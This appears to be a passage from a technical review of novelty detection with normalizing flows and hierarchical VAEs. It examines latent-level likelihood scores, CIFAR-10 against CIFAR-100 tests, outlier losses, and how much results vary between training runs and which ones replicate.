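Kirichenko and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about flows by displaying the models' latent variables as pictures. They reversed only the steps that rearrange pixels into channels, which put each latent variable back at its position in the image. For a RealNVP trained on Fashion-MNIST, the pictures looked like noise, but the edges of an MNIST digit were still recognisable.

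The edges became clearer when the group averaged over 40 versions of the latent code, which differ because flows add a little random noise to the pixel values before transforming them. A Glow model trained on clothing gave similar pictures. In a RealNVP model trained on CelebA, the latent variables showed the outlines of house numbers and some edges of the faces. The group concluded that flows encode what an image looks like rather than what it depicts.

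RealNVP's latents did separate familiar from unfamiliar images when batch normalisation rescaled activations using averages from the current batch of images rather than the training set. The clothing latents then showed no visible structure, while the digit's shape remained clear. The latent code can therefore be used to tell that an image is unfamiliar, even if the signal comes from edges.

Coupling layers with a checkerboard mask can achieve a high likelihood by copying neighbouring pixels, without representing objects. The channel-wise masks that RealNVP and Glow also use have the same effect. Before applying them, the network rearranges each 2 × 2 block of pixels into four channels, so each channel is a lower-resolution copy of the image. Predicting one channel from the others therefore still means predicting pixels from their neighbours.

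Kirichenko et al. call the other mechanism *co-adaptation*. It appeared when each layer received only the top or bottom half of the image, and earlier layers stored information that later layers decoded. In a three-layer flow of this kind, the first layer predicts its hidden half badly, but the second and third predict theirs almost perfectly, even for digits. Kirichenko et al. suspect that co-adaptation also happens with ordinary masks.

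### Changing the coupling layers

If these mechanisms cause the failure, blocking them should improve detection. The group tried two changes. The first was a *cycle mask*, which divides the image into quadrants and updates each from the previous one, so information about a quadrant must pass through several layers before it can help predict that same quadrant. The second was a bottleneck in the networks that compute the shift and log-scale. It limits the information passing through them to $l$ numbers, too few to copy all the pixels.

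| Coupling layers | Fashion-MNIST against MNIST | CelebA against SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard mask | MNIST more likely | SVHN more likely |
| Top and bottom halves | MNIST more likely, but ranking improves | SVHN more likely, but ranking improves |
| Cycle mask | Fashion-MNIST more likely | SVHN slightly more likely |
| Bottleneck | Fashion-MNIST more likely, with less overlap at $l$ = 10 or 50 than at 100 | SVHN slightly more likely, with better ranking as $l$ falls from 150 to 30 |

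The entries describe average likelihoods. Kirichenko et al. published histograms for these experiments but no AUROC values. For comparison, their standard RealNVP scored 10.8 on the first pair and 6.3 on the second, though it differs in other ways from the flows in the mask experiments. Both changes correct the order on grey-scale images but only reduce the problem on faces.

Narrowing the bottleneck lowered the likelihood of digits but barely changed that of clothing. With $l$ = 10, the networks could no longer predict a digit's hidden pixels accurately, and the shifts and log-scales in the middle layers resembled clothing. Similarly, a VAE produces clothing shapes when it reconstructs a digit from its upper layers. In this flow, however, the effect came from restricting capacity within the coupling layers rather than from using an upper level. Small capacity may therefore matter more than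 a high position in making a representation specific to its training data.

### Whether the findings conflict

The visible edges are compatible with the swapping experiment because the two groups examined different variables. Schirrmeister's group isolated the last scale of a three-scale Glow, while Kirichenko's group worked mostly with RealNVP and displayed the entire latent code. In their three-scale models for colour images, three quarters of that code comes from the first two scales, and in their two-scale models for grey-scale images, half comes from the first. If the lower scales handle fine detail, edges should appear in their variables.

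The groups could still disagree about the last scale. Its coupling layers work like those below, so they can also predict some features of a region from other features of the same region. Each position on Glow's 4 × 4 grid corresponds to an 8 × 8 block of pixels, although the convolutions also bring in information from surrounding blocks. This design does not reserve the last scale for objects. One could test whether the last scale encodes objects by displaying $z_3$ alone and measuring how well its coupling layers predict the features of unfamiliar images.

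Another experiment by Kirichenko's group shows that a flow can learn content even when its latent variables look like a noisy drawing of the input. The group took a RealNVP trained on CelebA, replaced the latent variables for a 10 × 10 square in the centre of an image with random Gaussian values, and ran the flow backwards. The surroundings hardly changed, which confirms that the latent variables correspond to positions. The model added a face in the centre, even to house numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs, and partly matched it to the background. The transformation that turns noise into images therefore encodes what faces look like, yet the same kind of model gives house numbers a higher likelihood than faces.

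### How much class information is worth in training

Training by likelihood gives a model very little reason to represent object classes as such. If a model fits the data perfectly, telling it an image's label $y$ shortens the image's code by an average of

$$I(x;y) = H(y) - H(y|x) \le H(y) = \log_2 10 \approx 3.3 \text{ bits}$$

for the ten equally common classes of CIFAR-10. The image itself takes about 10,400 bits, so the label is worth at most 0.001 bits per dimension. When Maaløe and colleagues trained the same BIVA three times on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation between runs was 0.013, twelve times as much.

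An imperfect model could gain more than this from the label. An object's outline, pose and position are worth many more bits than its category because they help predict many pixels. Maximum likelihood training therefore favors upper levels that represent shape and arrangement, but does little to make them group images by class.

*On the Separability of Information in Diffusion Models* (2025) likewise argues that class accounts for only a small part of the information in an image, and illustrates this with autoencoders that compress MNIST digits to two numbers. With a Gaussian decoder, which blurs fine detail, the codes formed distinct clusters for different digits. The clusters blended together when the autoencoder used a diffusion decoder, which reproduces fine detail, because details common to all digits took up much of the code. Longer codes separated the digits better.

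The information in a small latent layer depends on how much detail the rest of the model captures, so the layer does not necessarily encode the category. This gives some support to hierarchical models, since their lower levels can capture fine detail and leave the upper levels to represent shape.

Some recent models add class or object information by other means. *Flowing Backwards* (2025) notes that likelihood training alone does not make a flow's intermediate features meaningful, and adds a loss that aligns TarFlow's features, patch by patch, with those of a pretrained vision model. *SRC-Flow* (2026) compresses the features of a pretrained network and trains a flow on the compressed features instead of pixels, much as Kirichenko's group did with EfficientNet.

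For VAEs, *ε-Seg* (2025) uses a few labels to segment microscope images by class. It gives each class its own area of the latent space and adds a loss that groups similar content at every level of the hierarchy. All three of these designs supply information that their designers did not expect likelihood training to provide, though none targets novelty detection.

### Tests that would separate the two accounts

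One could test whether a score depends on content or coarse appearance by changing the object in an image while keeping its colours, contrast, smoothness and layout fixed, and then changing those properties while keeping the object fixed. A score based on content should respond strongly to the first change and weakly to the second, with the opposite pattern for a score based on coarse appearance.

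A good first test would use hybrids that combine one image's Fourier amplitudes with another's phases. Schirrmeister's group reported how the full likelihood ranks these hybrids, and the same images could show whether $c_3$ follows the recognisable content. Detecting CIFAR-100 with a CIFAR-10 model approximates, on whole datasets, a change in content with similar rendering. The brain scans approximate the reverse, because the kind of object stays the same and the rendering changes. On the scans, $c_3$ did little better than guessing, as expected if it depends on content. However, the full likelihood also did little better than guessing, so the test hardly separates a score based on content from one based on pixels.

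Linear probes at each level would show where class information is easiest to read out. BIVA misclassified only 0.83 per cent of MNIST test images with labels for just 100 digits, but that result does not show where that is. Maaløe's group trained that version with the labels, and its classifier received the image itself and latent variables from every layer except the top.

Havtorn and colleagues report an approximate version of the second change in their additional results. They tested their Fashion-MNIST model on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Omniglot images are mostly white, which makes them artificially easy to tell from clothing, so the group also tested the same characters with black and white reversed. Both versions are novel to the model.

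| Score | Omniglot | Omniglot, reversed |
|---|---|---|
| ELBO | 89.8 | 26.1 |
| $\mathcal{L}^{>1}$ | 99.1 | 45.0 |
| $\mathcal{L}^{>2}$ | 100.0 | 55.7 |
| Best layer likelihood ratio | 100.0 | 95.4 |

For $\mathcal{L}^{>2}$, the encoder supplies only the top layer, which has eight numbers, yet reversing the brightness takes the AUROC from perfect to slightly better than chance. Inferring only the top layer is therefore not enough to make a score depend on content. The drop does not prove that the top layer encodes brightness, because the bound also includes the decoder's pixel probabilities, and a white background is very improbable under a model that expects a black one. The layer likelihood ratio loses only 4.6 points, although its best level changes from $k = 2$ to $k = 1$ between the two versions.

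## Results when the new images resemble the training images

A novelty score that depends on content should work even when the novel images differ from the training images only in the objects they show. Researchers usually test this by training a model on CIFAR-10 and treating CIFAR-100 images as novel.

### Why CIFAR-100 is a harder test than SVHN

Both CIFAR collections are labelled selections from Tiny Images and have the same resolution, so a general model of photographs assigns them almost equal likelihoods. Under the Glow model that Schirrmeister and colleagues trained on Tiny Images, CIFAR-10 takes 3.41 bits per dimension, CIFAR-100 takes 3.43 and SVHN takes 2.34. CIFAR-10 therefore differs from CIFAR-100 by about 60 bits per image and from SVHN by about 3,300.

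A shared resolution matters because resizing alone can determine a detector's score. *The Signal in the Noise* cites an experiment in which Heng and colleagues tested a diffusion-based detector on CIFAR-10 against CelebA faces. The detector scored 99.9 when they enlarged the smaller pictures and 50.2 when they shrank the larger ones. Enlarging blurs pictures, and the blur was apparently enough for the detector to tell the two datasets apart.

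The test is itself flawed because CIFAR-100 includes buses, pickup trucks, wolves and leopards, which closely resemble CIFAR-10's trucks, dogs and cats. A detector that accepts a pickup truck as familiar loses points for a defensible judgement. This overlap lowers the best achievable score, but only slightly. If a detector ranks a fraction $f$ of the novel images at chance and all the others perfectly, its AUROC is $100 - 50f$. Ten indistinguishable classes out of 100 would still allow a score of 95. Related classes alone could hold a detector down to 60 only if they made up four fifths of CIFAR-100.

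Some pixel cues also still affect the reference-model ratio. Schirrmeister's group used the ratio from a CIFAR-10 model to rank 120,000 images from Tiny Images, and the images ranked most familiar tended to be blue. Some showed birds and planes. But two of CIFAR-10's ten classes are aeroplanes and ships, so a score that favours sky and water could separate the two collections slightly without detecting any objects.

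### The final-scale score on CIFAR-100

The table gives the AUROC of each part of Glow's log-likelihood for models trained on CIFAR-10 without the outlier loss. The last column gives the AUROC after subtracting the same part under the Tiny Images model.

| Part of the log-likelihood | Alone | Minus the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 51.7 | 66.8 |
| $c_1$ | 50.7 | 55.7 |
| $c_2$ | 53.5 | 56.3 |
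| $c_3$ | 60.0 | 66.1 |

The final scale scores best of the three, but a score of 60 means that it ranks the CIFAR-100 image as more novel in only 60 of 100 random pairs of one CIFAR-10 and one CIFAR-100 image. If the scores of both collections followed normal distributions with the same spread, a threshold that wrongly flags 5 per cent of CIFAR-10 images would catch about 10 per cent of CIFAR-100 images. With the final scale's score of 92.9 against SVHN, such a threshold would catch about two thirds of SVHN images.

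The last column is more encouraging for the upper levels. Subtracting the reference raises the final-scale score from 60.0 to 66.1, whereas it made that score worse against SVHN and LSUN. The result is almost as high as the ratio for the full likelihood, even though the final scale holds only a quarter of Glow's variables.

It is less clear whether the 60.0 reflects anything the model learned from CIFAR-10 in particular. If a score orders images the same way whatever the model's training set, its AUROCs in the two directions add up to 100, because every pair it ranks correctly when CIFAR-10 is the familiar set is ranked wrongly when CIFAR-100 is. The full likelihood's AUROCs are 51.7 and 49.2, a total of 100.9, so the choice of training set hardly affects it.

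With CIFAR-10 as the training set, the likelihood corrected by PNG file size scores 57.3, less than three points below the final scale. With CIFAR-100 as the training set, it scores 44.1. The two scores total 101.4, and a fixed preference would total 100, so nearly all of the method's apparent success comes from a fixed preference for CIFAR-10 images over CIFAR-100 images. The reference-model ratio depends on training, since its scores of 66.8 and 52.8 total 119.6. Schirrmeister and colleagues give no reverse figure for the final scale without the outlier loss, so its 60.0 could reflect learning, a fixed preference, or both.

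The model started as a Glow trained on Tiny Images and was then trained on CIFAR-10. Starting this way can improve detection. Among models trained on CIFAR-100, those that started from Tiny Images were about 6 per cent better at detection with the reference-model ratio than those trained only on CIFAR-100 for twice as long.

### Adding outside images and labels

Training against Tiny Images with the outlier loss raises the final-scale score on CIFAR-100 from 60.0 to 85.4. The next table compares methods by what they use besides unlabelled training images. Every Glow in the table started from the Tiny Images model.

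| Method | Further information | CIFAR-10 model, CIFAR-100 novel | CIFAR-100 model, CIFAR-10 novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, full likelihood | None | 51.7 | 49.2 |
| Glow, reference-model ratio | Tiny Images as reference | 66.8 | 52.8 |
| Glow with outlier loss, final scale | Tiny Images in training | 85.4 | 61.9 |
| Classifier, training set or Tiny Images | Tiny Images in training | 89 | 70 |
| Glow with outlier loss, final scale | Tiny Images and class labels | 88.3 | 67.0 |
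| Classifier with its own outlier loss | Outside images and class labels | 93.3 | 75.7 |

The outlier loss raises the full likelihood's score from 51.7 to 84.9. The final scale's score also rises, but by less, so its lead shrinks from 8.3 points to 0.5. That lead is smaller than the standard deviation of the final-scale score across training runs (0.7), so the choice of level makes no visible difference on this pair once a model has trained against outside images.

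The density model isn't essential either. The classifier in the fourth row, which has no class labels, beats the final-scale score in both directions. The classifier in the last row also beats the Glow that has class labels, by 5.0 and 8.7 points. Against SVHN, the final-scale score with the outlier loss does better than the unlabelled classifier, with 96.4 against 93 when the training set is CIFAR-10 and 84.5 against 73 when it is CIFAR-100. The density model thus has an advantage only where the pixel statistics differ.

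To use class labels, Schirrmeister's group replaced Glow's single latent Gaussian with a mixture that has one component for each class. For each component, they used images from all the other classes as additional outliers. These changes added 2.9 points in the first direction and 5.1 in the second.

#### Overlap between Tiny Images and CIFAR-100

Training on exact copies of the test images can explain very little of the jump from 60 to 85, although Tiny Images contains the CIFAR-100 pictures. The group used a random subset of one million of the 80 million images. Even if they left the CIFAR pictures in, the subset would contain only about 125 of CIFAR-100's 10,000 test images, and ranking all of these perfectly would add about half a point.

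Similar objects are a more serious concern. CIFAR-100 is a small selection from Tiny Images, so the rest of the collection must hold many more pictures of the same kinds of object. The outlier loss therefore trains the model to give bicycles and roses a low likelihood, and the model is then tested on other pictures of bicycles and roses. Measuring this effect would require removing all 100 kinds of object from the outside images and training again, an experiment Schirrmeister and colleagues do not report. Their only remark on the overlap concerns bits per dimension, which hardly change with the content of an image.

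However, a good part of the 85.4 comes from the form of the loss rather than from seeing similar objects. With an older outlier loss, which enforces a fixed margin between the likelihoods of familiar and outside images, the final-scale score reached only 71.7. Hendrycks and colleagues had earlier scored 68.5 using a margin loss with PixelCNN++ and an outside set without the CIFAR pictures.

#### The reverse direction

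With CIFAR-100 as the training set, the final-scale score reaches only 61.9, even with the outlier loss. This direction is probably harder for two reasons. CIFAR-100 is the most varied of the group's training sets and the most similar to Tiny Images, so the outside images differ less from the training images. Related classes also lower the score more, because a model trained on buses, pickup trucks, wolves and leopards is likely to accept trucks, dogs and cats.

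A similar drop appears on Tiny ImageNet, another varied collection of object photographs. The final-scale score with the outlier loss is 90.7 for a CIFAR-10 model and 77.3 for a CIFAR-100 model. This test is less strict than the CIFAR pair because the original photographs are larger and come from a different source.

### The missing test of the layer likelihood ratio

Havtorn and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 models only on SVHN, so they published no CIFAR-100 result for the best-known hierarchical VAE score. In their main experiments with the adaptive version of that score, Li and colleagues list SVHN, CelebA, Places365, Flower102 and LFWPeople as the novel colour images.

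Flower102, a collection of flower photographs, comes closest to the missing test because, like CIFAR-10, it consists of natural photographs, and CIFAR-10 has no flowers. With the adaptive ratio, an ordinary hierarchical VAE scored 45.2, which is worse than chance. BIVA scored 61.9 and the model with the informative loss scored 63.4, both close to the final scale's 60.0 on CIFAR-100. However, the flower photographs come from a different source than CIFAR-10, so they may offer extra cues.

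There is also a theoretical reason to expect less from the layer ratio on CIFAR-100 than on SVHN. Let $P$ be the familiar images and $Q$ the novel ones. The average gap in the ratio splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[LLR^{>k}] - \mathbb{E}_P[LLR^{>k}] = \big(\mathbb{E}_Q[\mathcal{L}] - \mathbb{E}_P[\mathcal{L}]\big) + \big(\mathbb{E}_P[\mathcal{L}^{>k}] - \mathbb{E}_Q[\mathcal{L}^{>k}]\big).$$

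In BIVA, the difference in ELBO accounted for 1.1 of the 6.5 bits per dimension that separated SVHN from CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 has about the same ELBO as CIFAR-10, so nearly all of the gap between them has to come from the upper-layer bound. Subtracting that bound from the ELBO could still improve the ranking by cancelling variation that the two share, so an experiment is needed to find out how much worse the likelihood ratio does on CIFAR-100.

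*Resultant* reports the only published test of both ratios on closely matched photographs. Li and colleagues trained models on CelebA, a collection of face photographs, and treated LFWPeople, another such collection, as novel. The layer ratio scored 59.9, the adaptive ratio 58.6 and plain likelihood 52.2. Because both collections show faces, a content-based detector should find little that is new, so these low scores are not evidence against the ratios as measures of content. They do suggest that the ratios provide little signal for detecting novelty when both the subject and the style match.

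### Scores without labels or outside images

*Rethinking Test-Time Likelihood* (Huang, He and Lui, 2024) compares detectors that learn only from unlabelled training images. Its table includes Havtorn's BIVA results but marks the entries for CIFAR-100 and flipped images as not available. The scores below are for models trained on CIFAR-10. DoSE checks whether several statistics of a density model take typical values, the Fisher method combines statistical tests, and LMD and DDPM use diffusion models.

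| Method | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 upside down |
|---|---|---|
| ELBO of a VAE | 54 | 56 |
| DoSE | 57 | 53 |
| Fisher | 59 | |
| LMD | 61 | |
| DDPM | | 63 |
| LPath, one VAE | 62 | 61 |
| LPath, two VAEs | 62 | 65 |

LPath is the paper's own method, and it uses no hierarchy of latent variables. Huang and colleagues argue that a VAE's likelihood mixes evidence from the pixels with evidence from the latent code, so one can cancel the other. They therefore record the reconstruction error, the length of the encoder's mean vector and the length of its vector of standard deviations for each image. A simple statistical model fitted to the training images then flags unusual combinations of these three numbers. In the two-VAE version, the reconstruction error comes from a VAE with only one or two latent dimensions, and the other two numbers come from a VAE with about a thousand.

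Even with pretraining on Tiny Images, the final-scale score of 60.0 is within the range of these methods, and a small VAE with a single latent vector does slightly better. If Glow's upper levels encode which objects are familiar, this gives the final-scale score no measurable advantage here over methods that don't rely on upper levels.

#### A guarantee that weakens as the datasets get closer

Huang and colleagues also prove a detection guarantee, and its conditions help to explain why near-distribution tests are hard. Let $m$ be the distance in pixel space between familiar and novel images after one discards a small share of each. Suppose that the encoder never gives nearby codes to very different images. More exactly, if a set of codes fits in a ball of diameter $d$, the images that produce them lie within $Kd + k$ of each other, for some constants $K$ and $k$. Then, apart from the discarded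 share, at least one of two things is true of a novel image. Either its latent code differs from those of familiar images, with means at least

$$\frac{m-k}{K}$$

apart and the same bound for the standard deviations, or the VAE's reconstruction error for it exceeds another bound, which also grows with $m$.

The theorem requires $m$ to be more than twice the largest reconstruction error on familiar images. When two datasets are close together, $m$ is small, so this condition may fail, and the bound on the codes is uninformative once $m$ drops to $k$. The hardest case is a novel image that receives a familiar code and is reconstructed well, because neither its code nor its reconstruction error distinguishes it from familiar images. The constants are also hard to estimate for a real network, so the theorem gives no numerical prediction for CIFAR-100.

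#### Flipped images

Flipping an image rearranges its pixels without changing their values, so its colours, contrast and smoothness stay the same. The best method in the comparison scores only 65 on CIFAR-10 images turned upside down, and every method in the table scores between 50 and 53 on CIFAR-10 images mirrored from left to right.

A mirrored car is still an ordinary car, so a low score on mirrored photographs is not a failure. Schirrmeister's group included mirrored images when training their Glows on CIFAR-10, so a score of 50 would be correct for those models. Upside-down photographs are a better test of whether a method can detect a change in a scene's layout, but they cannot show whether it can detect a new kind of object, because the objects are the same.

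Flips are easier to detect on aligned images, but they are a less informative test. Plain ELBO scores 83 on upside-down Fashion-MNIST clothing, and the best method scores 89. The garments are in a standard position, so a model can detect a flip just from which pixels are usually bright.

#### Recent papers

Two papers from 2026, *The Signal in the Noise* and one by Kim and Yoon, report strong results on SVHN but no results for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. Kim and Yoon trained flows on both CIFAR datasets, so they could have tested one against the other without further training.

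The omission matters most for Kim and Yoon, because their method uses ImageNet features, which might separate the CIFAR datasets much better than pixel densities do. Such a result would need to be compared with those of methods that use labels and outside images, where the best score is 93.3, rather than with the unsupervised scores in the low sixties.

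## Whether the gains survive other choices of level, dataset and training run

Many of the best results for upper-level scores come from one level, one pair of datasets and one trained model. A user has to choose the level before any novel image arrives, can't control what kind of novelty will appear, and will usually train only one model.

### Choosing the level after seeing the novel images

Havtorn and colleagues computed the layer likelihood ratio at several levels $k$ and reported the highest AUROC for each novel dataset. Choosing $k$ by AUROC requires already having labelled examples of the novel images that the detector is supposed to find.

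The best level changed from test to test. For the Fashion-MNIST model it was $k = 1$ against MNIST digits, notMNIST letters and cursive Japanese characters, but $k = 2$ against Omniglot characters and SmallNORB toys. For the colour model it was $k = 2$ when trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, and $k = 1$ with the datasets swapped. The tables list the ratio only at its best level, so they don't show how much a wrong choice lowers the score. Li and colleagues' three-layer CIFAR-10 model, for example, scored 93.0 against SVHN at $k = 2$ but 68.4 at $k = 1$.

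Picking the best level also produces apparent gains where there are none. Suppose a ten-layer model gives nine ratios, none of which detects novelty on average, and their AUROCs on any given dataset vary independently around 50 with a standard deviation of 10 points. The best of the nine will then average about 65. Real levels are not independent, so the effect is smaller, but it always raises the published figure.

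### The false alarms from testing every level

For practical use, Havtorn's group propose a different rule, which is to compute the ratio at every level for a set of familiar images and flag a new image if its ratio is unusual at any level. The rule needs no novel images, but each extra level is another chance to flag a familiar image by mistake.

If each of $m$ levels flags 5 per cent of familiar images, and the levels err independently, the share of familiar images flagged at least once is

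$$1 - 0.95^m.$$

| Layers in the model | Ratios tested | False alarms at 5 per cent per level | Threshold per level for 5 per cent overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 9.8 per cent | 2.5 per cent |
| 5 | 4 | 18.5 per cent | 1.3 per cent |
| 10 | 9 | 37.0 per cent | 0.57 per cent |

A system that screens 10,000 familiar images a day with the ten-layer model would raise about 3,700 false alarms instead of 500. Stricter thresholds bring the number back down but miss more novel images. The ten-layer BIVA's best ratio scored 89.1 against SVHN. If both sets of scores follow normal distributions with the same spread, that ratio would catch about 54 per cent of house numbers with a 5 per cent threshold and about 22 per cent with the 0.57 per cent threshold, although other levels may catch some of the rest. The same assumption predicts 18 per cent false alarms at the threshold that catches 80 per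 cent of house numbers, and Havtorn's group measured 17.

Assuming the levels are independent overstates the false-alarm rate, because all the ratios share the same ELBO and neighbouring ones share most of their layers. If the levels agreed perfectly, the rate would stay at 5 per cent. To avoid guessing how closely they agree, one can rank each familiar image at every level, keep its most extreme rank, and set a single threshold on those extremes. *The Signal in the Noise* combines its two statistics similarly.

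The published AUROCs don't measure the any-level rule, because they count only high ratios as signs of novelty, whereas the rule flags a ratio that differs from the familiar ones in either direction. At $k = 1$ the simpler colour model gives house numbers a much lower average ratio than CIFAR-10 images, so the rule might flag some of them at that level. Havtorn's group suggest that choosing $k$ separately for each image may work slightly better than their published figures. That is possible, but familiar images would also be scored at their most unusual level, so only a test could show whether it does.

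### Scores that avoid choosing a level

Li and colleagues call the selection of $k$ on novel test images cherry-picking, and their adaptive ratio avoids it by combining all levels with a fixed formula. In their own three-layer model, the simpler fixed rule of always inferring only the top layer does as well, with an AUROC 0.4 points above the adaptive ratio's on both standard pairs.

The same objection could apply to other choices. Li's group say that many definitions of the weights are possible and that they use the log-likelihood for brevity. They also use a five-layer model for their main comparison and a three-layer one for their wider tests. They do not explain in the main text how they chose the depth, the layer sizes or the form of the score. If they compared options by results on SVHN, the novel images influenced the design even though the method no longer uses $k$.

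Williamson and colleagues openly define the best ratio $r$ between the sizes of neighbouring layers as the one with the highest average performance on the novel datasets, and then report its performance on those same datasets.

The choice of $r$ is partly defensible, because the same value usually gives the best result on every novel dataset for a given training set. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, choosing on SVHN alone gives $r = 0.25$, which also has the best result on CelebA faces, 96.5. With Fashion-MNIST as the training set, choosing on MNIST gives $r = 0.75$, which is also best on the Japanese characters. This is better evidence than the published comparison with the usual layer sizes on SVHN, where $r = 0.25$ leads by only 0.7 points. But there are only two novel datasets for CIFAR-10, and every layout in the grey-scale tests scored 100 on Omniglot, so that dataset doesn't distinguish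 between them.

### Other novel photographs

Li and colleagues tested three-layer CIFAR-10 models on photographs of faces (CelebA and LFWPeople), places (Places365) and flowers (Flower102), using the adaptive ratio throughout. The ladder VAE in the table is a hierarchical VAE with top-down inference.

| Model | CelebA | Places365 | Flower102 | LFWPeople |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain hierarchical VAE | 39.8 | 40.1 | 45.2 | 42.5 |
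| Ladder VAE | 53.1 | 56.2 | 56.5 | 63.0 |
| BIVA | 70.5 | 60.1 | 61.9 | 75.2 |
| With the informative loss | 72.1 | 63.3 | 63.4 | 83.0 |

The plain model does worse than chance on all four. The model with the informative loss, which trains the upper layers to reconstruct the image, does best on all four but averages 70. Against SVHN, the same kind of model scored 92.6, and the five-layer version in the main comparison scored 94.2.

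The difference between novel datasets is clearer in the false alarm rates. At the threshold that catches 80 per cent of the novel images, the informative model wrongly flags 11 per cent of CIFAR-10 images when the novel set is SVHN. The rate rises to 29 per cent for LFWPeople, 49 for CelebA, 63 for Places365 and 71 for Flower102. A false alarm rate as high as the one for Flower102 leaves the model with little practical use as a filter.

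These collections are not near-distribution tests like CIFAR-100, since a face or a flower is plainly different from a lorry or a frog. CIFAR-10 has no classes for people or flowers, so a score based on content should rate them as novel. The results fit better with a score that depends on how smooth or simple an image is, because house numbers differ from CIFAR-10 in that respect much more than ordinary photographs do.

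### Variation between training runs

Williamson and colleagues retrained each of their CIFAR-10 layouts and published means and standard deviations. The first five layouts in the table are the controls, which don't shrink by a constant factor.

| Sizes of $z_1$, $z_2$, $z_3$ | SVHN | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| 42, 91, 91 | 28.7 ± 2.1 | 73.3 ± 1.2 |
| 56, 80, 98 | 26.3 ± 1.3 | 76.4 ± 4.8 |
| 56, 112, 56 | 57.4 ± 23.4 | 82.8 ± 10.6 |
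| 70, 77, 77 | 68.2 ± 32.2 | 85.1 ± 10.7 |
| 91, 42, 91 | 87.1 ± 1.4 | 82.3 ± 1.9 |
| 202, 20, 2 | 31.0 ± 3.3 | 70.4 ± 1.7 |
| 170, 43, 11 | 88.0 ± 5.9 | 96.5 ± 1.3 |
| 128, 64, 32 | 87.3 ± 12.7 | 93.1 ± 1.4 |
| 97, 73, 54 | 84.6 ± 8.5 | 85.8 ± 4.8 |

Each AUROC uses 10,000 images per dataset, so the choice of images changes an AUROC near 90 by only about 0.2 points. Nearly all of the spread therefore comes from training.

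Williamson's group do not state how many times they trained each layout, but they seem to have done so three times. One false-alarm rate in their grey-scale results has a mean of 0.0257 and a standard deviation of 0.0445. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{3}$ times the mean, as it would be if two of three runs had no false alarms.

If the figure of 68.2 ± 32.2 for the 70, 77, 77 layout comes from three runs, the lowest must lie between 31 and 36, because no AUROC can exceed 100. Two runs near 87 and one near 31 would fit, and seven of the other eight layouts have averages near either 87 or 30. The eighth, 56, 112, 56, averages 57.4 with a spread of 23.4, so its runs also differed widely. Training may therefore often end in one of two states, one where the ratio detects house numbers and one where it ranks them the wrong way round. A user who trains a single model and has no house numbers to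 test it on would not know which state it had reached.

The standard layout of 128, 64 and 32 varies less, but by the same reasoning one of its runs scored only about 73 to 75. Havtorn's group published 81.1 for their model with these sizes, which is well within the spread. A score of 75.2, the lowest among the ordinarily trained models in Li's comparison, would not be surprising either.

This spread weakens several comparisons that rest on single figures. BIVA's lead over the simpler model in Havtorn's results is 8.0 points, less than one standard deviation for the standard layout. In Li's comparison, the informative loss beats ordinary training on SVHN by 6.7 to 17.8 points, and the larger gap is about 1.4 standard deviations. The gains may still be real, since deeper or better-trained models could vary less. But with a standard deviation of 12.7, establishing a 5-point gain at two standard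 errors would take about 50 runs of each model, and a 20-point gain about four runs of each. Training a colour model took Williamson's group more than 200 hours on one consumer graphics card, which probably explains why nobody has done the larger experiment.

Other scores computed from hierarchical VAEs also vary between runs. In *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (2022), Bergamin, Havtorn, Maaløe and colleagues trained five hierarchical VAEs with the same architecture and procedure. A statistic based on the gradient of the log-likelihood varied most on CIFAR-10, while on Fashion-MNIST the most variable score was typicality, which checks whether the likelihood is close to its usual value for familiar images. They did not test the layer ratio in this experiment.

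### Conflicting results on CelebA

Variation between runs can't explain the difference between the two CelebA results. With the same listed layer sizes, Williamson's group got 93.1 ± 1.4 and Li's group got 39.8. Even the control layouts, which Williamson's group expected to do worse, scored between 73.3 and 85.1. The two experiments differ in several ways.

| | Williamson and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
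|---|---|---|
| Score | Layer ratio, apparently $k = 2$ | Adaptive ratio |
| Importance samples | 1,000 | None mentioned |
| Training | 2,000 epochs | At most 1,000 epochs |
| Free bits | Yes | None mentioned |

*Free bits* let a layer carry a small amount of information without a penalty, to discourage posterior collapse. If the plain model in Li's comparison did not use free bits and its upper layers collapsed, the ratio would no longer depend on the information the encoder extracted from the image. The adaptive weights could also have worsened the plain model's results, although they changed the informative model's SVHN result by only 0.4 points.

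Differences in how the face images were prepared are another possible explanation. CelebA photographs are much larger than 32 × 32, so each group had to shrink and perhaps crop them, and differences in resizing can change a detector's score from near chance to near perfect. Williamson's layout with only two numbers in its top layer fails on SVHN, with a score of 31.0, but reaches 70.4 on the faces. Two numbers can hold very little about an image's content, so part of the signal on the faces probably comes from simple differences in the pixels.

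The two groups also disagree about which dataset is harder. In Williamson's results, the standard layout detects faces slightly better than house numbers, while Li's informative model detects them much worse, at 72.1 for faces and 92.6 for house numbers. Computing both scores with the same trained model on the same resized faces would show how much of the disagreement comes from the score. Until then, neither 93.1 nor 39.8 is a safe estimate of how well an ordinary hierarchical VAE detects faces.

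### Variation in the flow scores

Glow's final-scale score looks much steadier. Schirrmeister and colleagues trained each model with three random seeds and published standard deviations for the models trained with the outlier loss. For the CIFAR-10 model, the final-scale score was 96.4 ± 1.4 against SVHN, 95.1 ± 1.2 against LSUN and 96.6 ± 1.2 against CelebA. For the CIFAR-100 model, the largest standard deviation without class labels was 2.1 points.

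Two design choices in the experiment would reduce the spread. All the models started from a Glow trained on Tiny Images, so they began with similar features at the last scale. The outlier loss also trained them directly to give outlier images a low likelihood. The 92.9 against SVHN without that loss is more interesting because it depends on the upper level alone. It is an average over three seeds, but Schirrmeister's group report no standard deviation for it.

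Glow models trained from scratch with different random weights may vary more than models that start from the same weights. Maximum likelihood does not fix how the lower scales stretch the features they pass on, but shared starting weights may make this stretching similar across runs. Schirrmeister's group used the same three-scale architecture throughout, so the effect of adding or removing a scale is also unknown.

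### Independent replications

The layer ratio appears in many comparison tables, but often because later papers copied the original figures. *Learning Hierarchical Features with Joint Latent Space Energy-Based Prior* lists 98.4 for the ratio and 26.8 for the ELBO on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST. Both match Havtorn's figures exactly, as do the two values for another measure, and retraining would be unlikely to reproduce all four.

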